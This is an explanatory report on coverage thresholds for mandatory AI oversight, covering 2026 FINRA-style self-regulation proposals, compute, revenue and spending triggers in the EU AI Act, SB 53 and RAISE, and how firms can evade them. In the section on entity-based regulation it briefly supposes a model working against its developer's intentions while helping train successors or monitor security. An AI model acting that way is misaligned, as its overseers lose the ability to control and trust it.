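# Coverage thresholds for mandatory oversight of AI developers, and how firms evade them

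## What a coverage threshold decides, and where mandatory AI oversight stands

A coverage threshold determines which firms or models a law binds. Laws on artificial intelligence need one because many companies, universities and hobbyists train AI models, but legislators mostly want to put heavy safety duties on the few whose models could do large-scale harm. A law's trigger is the quantity it measures against the threshold. Triggers in use or under discussion include the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue or spending, the model's abilities, and its number of users. A firm on the regulated side of the threshold is a covered developer.

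One idea that gained support in Washington during 2026 is to have AI companies police each other through an industry body that every major developer must join. The coverage threshold matters a great deal here because such a body can write rules for, inspect and fine only its members, and a statute has to define who they are. If a company can train a dangerous model and still fall outside the definition, the body has no authority over it.

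### The FINRA model

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government supervisor. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how FINRA works. Every brokerage firm must belong to it to trade securities, and more than 3,000 do. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA drafts the rules, and the SEC approves or reverses them. FINRA's staff examine members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A member who objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that expulsion from FINRA may amount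 to expulsion from the securities business.

Any firm that deals in securities is a broker, from a two-person firm to a large bank, so it is easy to decide who must join FINRA. But a graduate student can train an AI model in an afternoon, so an AI version of FINRA needs some measure of size or danger to decide which developers must join.

### The trigger as a stand-in for risk

Legislators care about the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, but nobody can measure that chance in advance, so a statute has to measure something correlated with it. In a July follow-up article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposed a floor on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, while conceding that this measures the scale of training and not what the model can do.

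Any stand-in of this kind will be both under-inclusive and over-inclusive. It will miss some firms that pose the risk, such as a small company whose unusually efficient training run produces a dangerous model, and catch some that do not, such as a company that uses an enormous amount of computing for weather forecasts. Moving the threshold reduces one mistake but increases the other. For example, lowering it brings in the efficient small company along with many harmless ones. To reduce both mistakes at once, legislators need a trigger that tracks the danger more closely, and such triggers tend to be harder to measure.

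How to weigh the mistakes depends on the harm. Thomas argues for rules that apply before release because the harms are irreversible and mostly cannot be compensated. If so, missing a firm is much worse than auditing one unnecessarily, which wastes money and causes some delay.

### Why a firm might hold itself below the line

These mistakes would occur even if firms planned without considering the rule. But when all the duties begin at the threshold, a firm that exceeds it by one dollar faces the full cost of compliance, and firms can anticipate this.

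Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law covers AI developers with yearly revenue of $100 million or more, and that audits, safety staff and membership fees cost each covered developer $6 million a year. A company just under the threshold makes 20 cents of profit on every extra dollar of revenue. If it grows to $110 million, it gains about $2 million in profit but takes on $6 million in costs, leaving it about $4 million worse off. It needs $30 million in extra revenue to break even (6 ÷ 0.20). A company that could reach anything between $100 million and $130 million therefore makes more money by staying just below $100 million. One that could reach $200 million would gain about $20 million in profit, so it is better off growing even after the $6 million in costs. In general, if compliance costs C and the profit margin is m, firms do better by staying below the threshold unless they can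 exceed it by more than C/m in revenue. Economists call this clustering of firms just below a threshold "bunching", and they have measured it in banking.

The problem is worse if a company can get under the threshold on paper without staying small. Suppose a company has $180 million in revenue. Staying below the threshold would cost it $16 million in profit, so if its only other choice were to comply, it would grow and pay the $6 million. But if its lawyers can split it into two companies of $90 million each, for $1 million a year in extra administration, it saves $5 million and gives up no business. The incentive to evade then no longer fades as the company grows well past the threshold, but lasts as long as restructuring costs less than complying. This is why the wording of a threshold (what it adds together, whose revenue it counts) can matter as much as the number in it.

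Legislators can weaken the incentive by phasing in the duties above the threshold. If compliance in this example cost ten cents for each dollar of revenue above $100 million, the company would keep half its profit on every further dollar and would always earn more by growing.

Thomas thinks real AI developers would have only a weak incentive to stay below the threshold, because frontier models (the most capable ones of the day) already cost billions of dollars in compute and participation would cost little by comparison. This seems right for fees and paperwork but is less convincing for delay. The self-regulatory organization (SRO) that Thomas describes could suspend a model or block its release, and a lost month of sales may cost a developer far more than an audit. The firms closest to the threshold are also unlikely to have the largest budgets.

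### The proposals of 2026

Thomas's April article proposed that Congress create a supervising agency and require every AI company that meets certain parameters to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO). The suggested parameters were compute, revenue, and spending on AI research and development. The Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association to which every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI then belonged, would become the SRO, with perhaps a dozen members. Thomas argued that membership should be mandatory because a company that spends longer on testing releases its models later and loses customers, so it will not keep to a high standard unless its rivals must too. Thomas cited Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new releases and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". By the same reasoning, a threshold that left even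 one strong rival outside the SRO would bring back the pressure to lower standards.

In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI rules. Google's framework adopted the FINRA structure under the name "FARO", according to Thomas's July article. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan as a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

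Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, followed in July with an essay calling for a standards body funded by the leading labs. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that this body would develop the capability benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved useful, submission could become compulsory for any model that a company wanted to distribute in the United States. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both called the proposal thoughtful, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who directs research at the safety nonprofit LawZero, saw the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary submissions but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

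A government version surfaced within days. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, described a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it. Nobody had settled who would fund the regulator, which tests it would use or how far the SEC would supervise AI companies. Developers also had reasons to want more predictable oversight. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the interventions excessive.

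The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on July 23, said that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a FINRA-style regulator. The administration internally circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organization for makers of state-of-the-art models. The effort stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

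A signed order would still not have settled whether developers had to join. Thomas considers legislation essential because only a statute can make membership mandatory and the rules binding. Without one, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act and make compliance a condition of selling to the government, which would pressure developers without compelling them. Courts also let private bodies exercise regulatory power only under the supervision of public officials who have the final say. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, which the Cato Institute discusses, a federal appeals court found at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Cato would split the work among several specialized bodies, each under an existing agency, and leave it to the government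 to decide whether to shut a developer out of the market.

### What binds developers in December 2026

No law yet compels any AI developer to join a self-regulatory organization. On September 29, 2026, Trump met more than a dozen AI and technology chief executives at the White House (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). Six companies signed a voluntary federal accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The signatories promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, outside audits, and an independent board-level committee to review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump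 called the agreement "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

On December 3 the companies accepted deadlines for safety measures, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first compliance review by the board committee. The December list names SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

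An accord like this has no coverage threshold and covers only the developers that sign it. Most of the companies at the September meeting are not among the six signatories, though some of them may have no frontier model to audit.

Binding duties come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws and the European Union's AI Act set their own numerical thresholds, and under all three, developers answer to public authorities with no industry body in between.

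Congress is considering several bills but had passed none by early December. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with cosponsors from both parties, bears most directly on thresholds. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, among other duties, in tiers based on the developer's size. Tiers add duties in several small steps instead of one large one, which gives a firm less reason to stay below any single threshold but creates more thresholds. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which combined twice-yearly audits of the leading labs with a three-year freeze on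 state laws about AI development, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The Senate has produced more bills but made less progress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that negotiators had drafted a text that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Two weeks later, the bipartisan talks were reported to have stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on a separate bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). John Kennedy and Mark Warner each tried to pass a bill through the full Senate, but colleagues blocked both (The Express Tribune, *US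 Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026; Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Who pays and who votes

Membership in an SRO carries votes as well as duties, and Thomas warns that existing members would try to set the threshold to their own advantage. They might favor a low threshold because audits and delays burden smaller rivals more than a company with billions to spend. They might also favor a high one, which would let a handful of firms write the rules that other companies inherit when they grow past it. Thomas wants startups that develop new models to be members so that somebody represents their interests, even though people tend to think of an exemption as a favor to startups.

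In Thomas's April version, the labs' fees paid for the SRO and each member had a seat on the board. In the July version, members elect a limited number of industry governors, and independent governors outnumber them by two or three. A levy on compute providers funds the SRO, and the providers would pass it on to all their customers. A startup below the threshold would then help fund the SRO through its computing bills but have no vote on its rules. Foreign developers would also have to comply without a vote.

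In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies met government officials at the White House to discuss regulating frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the resulting rules remained private and that smaller labs were unhappy about it.

Another problem with Hassabis's design is that the body setting the benchmarks for "frontier" would depend on funding from the firms those benchmarks cover. Thomas would leave the threshold to the government supervisor. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, goes further and would give SROs only a narrow role beside public oversight.

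FINRA's own record gives the doubters some support. Kahn cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators and so is not neutral. SLCG found that FINRA labeled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year it could apply that label to high-risk firms, although SLCG counted at least 13 that qualified based on public information. Thomas wants a similar discretionary power for AI, called designation, which would allow a firm to be covered by name if it has plainly arranged itself to stay under the threshold. An industry-funded body might leave that power unused too.

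## Compute triggers: counting the operations used in training

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as their main trigger. During training, a developer feeds the model a very large amount of data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. For a leading model, the total number of operations has more than 25 digits, so legislators write their thresholds as powers of ten. The EU threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). California and New York set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher.

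President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked it on his first day in office (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill with thresholds for compute and cost.

### Estimating the total

Developers can estimate training compute from two numbers that they choose in advance: the number of parameters in the model (P) and the number of tokens, or word fragments, that it will train on (D). For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters on every token, the total is roughly

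C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about seven times the EU threshold but 72% of the American one. A developer that stopped there would have the AI Act's heaviest duties for model developers and none under SB 53 or RAISE. To reach 10^26 with a model of the same size, it would need nearly 42 trillion tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token. For those models, P counts only the parameters used on each token, which can be far fewer than the total.

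A developer can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain examples of both methods. One assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, runs at half that speed. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would need about 84 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model.

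The Commission accepts any method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. This margin is generous, but it matters only near the threshold. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and be above the threshold without knowing it.

### What goes into the count

None of the three laws relies on compute alone. SB 53 and RAISE apply only to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and design for general use. The EU's AI Act has two tiers. The Commission normally treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP doesn't qualify because it does only one kind of task. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic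 risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, counts along with the main run. So does the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

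Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its developer's software rewards good attempts, falls under the same rule because it changes the model's parameters. The compute used to generate the attempts probably counts too, since the attempts resemble synthetic data. But the developer can leave out the compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts.

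The Commission also lets developers leave out testing, calculations repeated only to save memory, the training of a stronger model that the new one learned from, and any compute that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans". This last exemption seems to cover a failed run whose parameters the developer throws away. Counting is harder when a developer trains five versions of a model and keeps the best. The reasoning about the 100 samples suggests counting all five, since the developer needed them all to find the best one, while the exemption for human lessons suggests counting only one. The guidelines do not settle this, and they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

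In the EU, splitting training into stages does not help a developer stay under the compute threshold. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pretraining run (the first and usually longest stage, on general data) and treats anything the same developer does to it afterwards, even after release, as work on the same model. Different rules apply when another firm modifies the model.

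The American definitions are shorter. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, finds that both laws count the original training run plus later fine-tuning and other modifications, which would include reinforcement learning. RAISE differs slightly in that it exempts universities' academic research and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Gluck's comparison includes no equivalent of the Commission's list, so a developer near 10^26 operations has to decide for itself whether "trained using" covers synthetic data or an abandoned run. Many of the duties in both laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

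### Estimates before training and the duty to notify

Developers have to reserve chips long before a large training run begins, so they know roughly how much compute they will use. The European Commission therefore expects them to estimate the cumulative total before the main run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, they must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. If it is below, they should keep monitoring the total through training and after release, and notify the Commission once they know the model will exceed the threshold.

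The developer of the 7.2 × 10^25-operation model would therefore have to notify the Commission before training begins. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it.

A developer may also argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures are not a valid argument, because in the Commission's view they reduce the risk without changing what kind of model it is. The developer must show that the model falls short of the most advanced models of the day. That standard rises every year, so a model trained with just over 10^25 operations has a better chance of meeting the test in 2026 than it had in 2023, although the legal threshold is the same.

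SB 53 and RAISE also apply before training ends. Gluck reports that a "frontier developer" includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. A developer that plans for 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds enough reinforcement learning to pass 10^26 would presumably become covered when it passed the threshold, or when it decided to add the extra training.

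### How a narrow count leaves work out

The accounting rules matter because developers calculate their own totals. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) identify three kinds of computation that a developer could argue for excluding to shrink its total: operations that the final model did not strictly need, such as multiplications by zero, even though the chips performed them; work outside the training run itself, such as preparing the data; and work that did not lead directly to the final model, such as training versions that were later rejected. They accuse the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, of inviting such exclusions with its 2024 recommendation to count only end-to-end training, without repeated calculations or discarded branches.

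The example below uses invented figures to show how much the choice can matter. It starts with the same 400-billion-parameter model and adds the other work its developer might do.

| Work | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.2 | Count | Count |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.2 | Count | Count |
| Private synthetic data, including rejected samples | 0.6 | Count | Count |
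| Reward models | 0.2 | Leave out | Count |
| An abandoned version of the main run | 1.5 | Probably leave out | Count |
| Trial runs for this model | 0.8 | Leave out | Count |
| Safety testing | 0.2 | Leave out | Leave out |
| **Total counted** | | **9.0** | **11.5** |

The model is far above the EU line under any counting method, but whether it exceeds the American line of 10 depends on the method. If California's attorney general read SB 53 as the Commission reads the AI Act, the model would fall 10% below the line and its developer would not be covered. A count like the one Casper and colleagues propose would put the model 15% above the line.

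Trial runs may well be larger than this. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas called such experiments essential before a company commits to a long pretraining run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for a better standard:

1. Developers should count all the compute and technical costs of a project, including rejected versions.
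2. They may leave out open models and data that they got free from others. Regulators might still make them count anything they had released themselves in, for example, the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model and then download it as a free resource.
3. They may leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, if it does not also make the model more capable.
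4. They may use reasonable estimates where exact figures are not practical.
5. They must produce an itemized report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Cost and compute should have separate thresholds, either of which is enough to trigger the rules.
7. Regulators should update the thresholds and standards regularly.

The sixth principle addresses a way to evade a single threshold by changing the source of data. If the only threshold were on compute, a developer could stay below it by paying people to write data, which takes no compute, instead of generating it with a model, which costs less but takes a lot. If the only threshold were on spending, the developer could do the reverse.

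The third would correct an odd result of the EU rules. Training a model to refuse criminal requests changes its parameters, so under the Commission's general rule the operations used count toward the total. A developer just below the threshold would have a small reason to do less of this training.

If everything counts, though, a wasteful developer would cross the line earlier than an efficient one with an equally capable model, even though abandoned runs do not make the released model any more dangerous. The Commission's method gives a better measure of the model. The broader count is harder to game but also harder to audit, because a large lab's experiments often serve several models at once and somebody has to decide which project they belong to. Casper and colleagues accept that some of these gray areas are unavoidable and leave the detailed standards to later work.

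### The case for compute

The best argument for compute is that developers and regulators know it early. A capability test requires a model that is at least partly trained, and revenue comes even later. The Commission also favors compute because it combines model size and the amount of data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily, though the Commission calls this number an "imperfect proxy".

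A compute threshold also exempts small firms without lawmakers having to define them. Toner and Fist, summarizing expert workshops held before any of these laws had passed, noted that the most compute-intensive models of the time cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Costs at the American threshold are still broadly in that range. If an H100 costs $2 per hour and runs at half its peak speed, 10^26 FLOP costs about $110 million. But 10^25 FLOP costs only about $11 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and the price will fall as chips improve.

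### Why the link to capability is weakening

A compute threshold works only as long as models trained with more compute are more capable. They usually are, but the relationship varies widely. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimated models' training compute from their benchmark scores and was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 scored as if it had been trained with 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but its developer used only 1.0 × 10^24, so a regulator looking only at compute would have underestimated it. By contrast, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, yet it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

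Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose the requirement halves every year. A dangerous capability that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP today would take 5 × 10^25 in two years, and a developer could then produce it without being covered by SB 53 or RAISE. Meanwhile, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, so models that are no longer exceptional also cross the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models while covering a growing number of unexceptional ones.

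All three laws count the operations used in reinforcement learning. But an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than one spent on pretraining, so two models with the same total can differ more in capability than they once did.

Computation at inference time, when people use the model, is a bigger problem because it is not training. A "reasoning" model can work through a problem at length before it answers, and often does better the longer it works, but its training compute stays the same. Caputo argued in early 2025 that gains from pretraining seemed to be slowing and that developers were turning to reasoning instead, which could leave compute-based laws aimed at the wrong target. Researchers disagreed even then about whether gains were slowing. But even if pretraining continues to improve, training compute becomes less informative if a developer can make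 a model substantially more capable without adding to it.

Caputo also doubted that the AI Act's other routes to coverage would make up for this. The 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption, and the Commission can designate models below it. But the Commission's AI Office has limited staff, who can use a clear number to decide where to look. Caputo expected the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies.

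*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It advised lawmakers to plan for updating the threshold value and for replacing the metric if it stops working.

### How many models and developers are above each line

Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 has 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu. Another 22 models were too close to the threshold or too poorly documented to rule out. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, had estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI labeled the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative.

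The numbers are almost certainly higher now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. By 2030 the middle projection exceeds 200. These figures do not count separate versions built from the same pretraining run, so a regulator that treated each version as its own model would face many more. The number of covered developers should grow more slowly than the number of models, because the same few companies release many of the largest ones.

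For the biggest labs, 10^25 operations is now a small amount. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running at half speed, that many H100s could perform the 7.2 × 10^25 operations in the example in about a day, though OpenAI needs many of its chips to serve users.

France and Germany pushed for a higher compute threshold to spare local firms, and Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a revision by April 2026 and that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but the changes listed in *EU AI Act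 News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, do not include the compute threshold.

### Who can check a developer's figure

The EU has the stronger powers. Developers of general-purpose models must document their computing resources and energy use and give the records to the AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This duty starts at the lower tier, around 10^23 FLOP, so the Office can request the records of a developer that reports 9 × 10^24. But developers of free, open-source models may not have to keep these records unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. A developer that wrongly places its open model below 10^25 could therefore also avoid keeping the records that would reveal the mistake.

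Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, order a model off the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to hold informal technical talks with developers before using these powers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

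The American states depend much more on the developer's honesty. Gluck's comparison of SB 53 and RAISE lists what developers must publish under each law and what large ones must file with New York's Department of Financial Services. These disclosures include contact details, release dates, owners and risk assessments, but no compute figure. A company that decides it is below 10^26 operations does not have to tell anyone how it decided. The attorney general of either state can sue a developer that ignores its duties, but would first need a reason to suspect that the law covers that developer. An employee might provide that reason, and SB 53 protects some whistleblowers.

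Outsiders can catch only large errors. If estimates from benchmark scores are typically off by a factor of two, they cannot distinguish 8 × 10^25 FLOP from 1.2 × 10^26. A 2026 Epoch AI summary still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run, even though xAI had released it in mid-2025 and frontier compute had been growing fivefold a year. Developers have probably trained larger models since then without publishing enough detail for anyone to estimate the compute used.

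Companies that rent out computing power have better information, because they know how many chips a customer used and for how long. Toner and Fist suggested that governments could require these companies to identify their largest customers and ask how they plan to use the chips. This would help least with the largest developers that own their data centers, but few people doubt that those developers exceed the threshold, and firms close to it are more likely to rent.

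## Revenue and spending triggers: measuring the company

Regulators can check a developer's revenue and spending more easily than the number of operations in its training runs, because accountants, investors and tax authorities already examine companies' finances. SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act all combine a compute threshold with a revenue or spending threshold. Legislators have mostly used these financial thresholds to spare small firms, so that a startup with one large model does not take on the same duties as Google. Some legal scholars would use revenue or spending instead of compute as the trigger.

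### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a law on advanced AI should apply to large developers as organizations. This entity-based regulation selects companies by a feature such as annual research budget and can then cover all of their risky activities. The main alternatives are model-based regulation, which attaches duties to particular models, and use-based regulation, which attaches them to particular uses, such as deciding who gets a loan.

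The idea of measuring the company comes partly from finance. Financial regulators supervise the bank because a financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail. Drug regulators approve one product at a time, because a pill does not change after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because their products change quickly and a fault in one system can spread to others. For example, a model that works against its developer's intentions might help train the next model or monitor the company's security.

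The sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Only work on general models counts, meaning models that learn from broad data and have the "express or foreseeable aim" of matching typical human reasoning across many tasks. The statute has no compute or revenue threshold. Because planned spending counts, a new lab with a $2 billion budget would be covered in its first year, before it had finished training a model.

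### What spending catches that compute misses

In September 2024, OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a compute threshold at that level would have missed it. A spending threshold would have covered OpenAI and all its models, without anyone having to measure o1-mini's training compute.

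Automated research makes the difference between compute and spending rules larger. Suppose a developer uses a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then trains a new model on that design with only 10^25 operations. Under a compute rule, lawmakers would have to decide whether the old model's coverage extends to the new one, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work. A spending rule avoids these questions because the developer paid for the research either way. It also counts payments for human-written data.

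Some dangers do not come from any single large model. A foreign government could steal the method behind a powerful model, or an employee could sabotage a safety system. A developer could also run hundreds of small models as a team, each below the compute threshold. A law that applies to the developer can require it to vet its staff and protect its secrets. Such a law also does not have to define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers keep modifying and combining old ones. It can instead require the developer to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training or running.

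These last advantages depend more on the duties a law imposes than on what triggers them. A law could use compute to decide which companies it covers and then impose duties on the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step, and it is close to what American legislators have done. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would require a developer to have a safety framework that covers its internal governance and the security of its model's parameters.

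### Objections to a spending test

A developer could divide its research budget among several companies so that none of them spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with this elsewhere, for example by treating banks under common control as one group and closely linked firms as a single employer. They also expect evasion to be obvious, since only five to ten American firms work at the frontier. This is convincing for famous labs but less so for a new company whose backers set up several entities from the start. In that case, the outcome would depend on how the statute defined an affiliate.

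The authors worry more about covering too few developers. If cheap models could help build a biological weapon, a $1 billion threshold would miss most of the developers that the law needed to cover. They reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks, and that governments would still need to study the most advanced systems. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for other developers, though they suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure. A spending trigger therefore suits a law about the newest dangers from the largest developers, but is a poor fit for a law about a known danger that many firms can produce.

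Spending is also hard to count, for some of the same reasons as compute. A company may use the same data center to train models and to serve customers, and someone has to decide how much of the cost is research. The same engineers may work on a general model in the morning and a narrow one in the afternoon. The problem is familiar from tax credits, where companies and tax authorities have long argued over what counts as research. The sample statute's language about matching human reasoning is harder to apply. A developer could deny having that aim, and a regulator would then have to prove that such a result was foreseeable.

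As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold will reach smaller and smaller companies. A spending threshold has the clear advantage of avoiding this, because $1 billion stays as hard to spend, except for inflation. In 2024, after critics pointed out that falling prices would soon bring ordinary models under SB 1047, the bill's sponsors added a condition that training must have cost at least $100 million.

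### The revenue tests in California and New York

SB 53 uses revenue to divide frontier developers into two groups. If a developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing a report when they release a new model and telling the state about serious safety incidents.

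The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue test of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September 2025, the committee was listing an increase to $500 million among the changes that had narrowed the bill in response to its opponents.

The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's and replaced the compute-cost threshold with one of $500 million in revenue. This changed which developers were covered, as well as how many, because the test now measured sales instead of spending on models. A well-funded lab with no customers would meet the original threshold but not the new one.

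Revenue also lags behind training. If a lab makes its first sales in January 2027 and earns $600 million that year, it will not count as a large developer under SB 53 until January 2028, and by then it may have trained several models.

### The federal tests

Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, followed the states in relying on revenue. It defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft also set a revenue floor of $50 million for every frontier developer, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify large ones. A lab with no sales would have escaped the draft's frontier duties.

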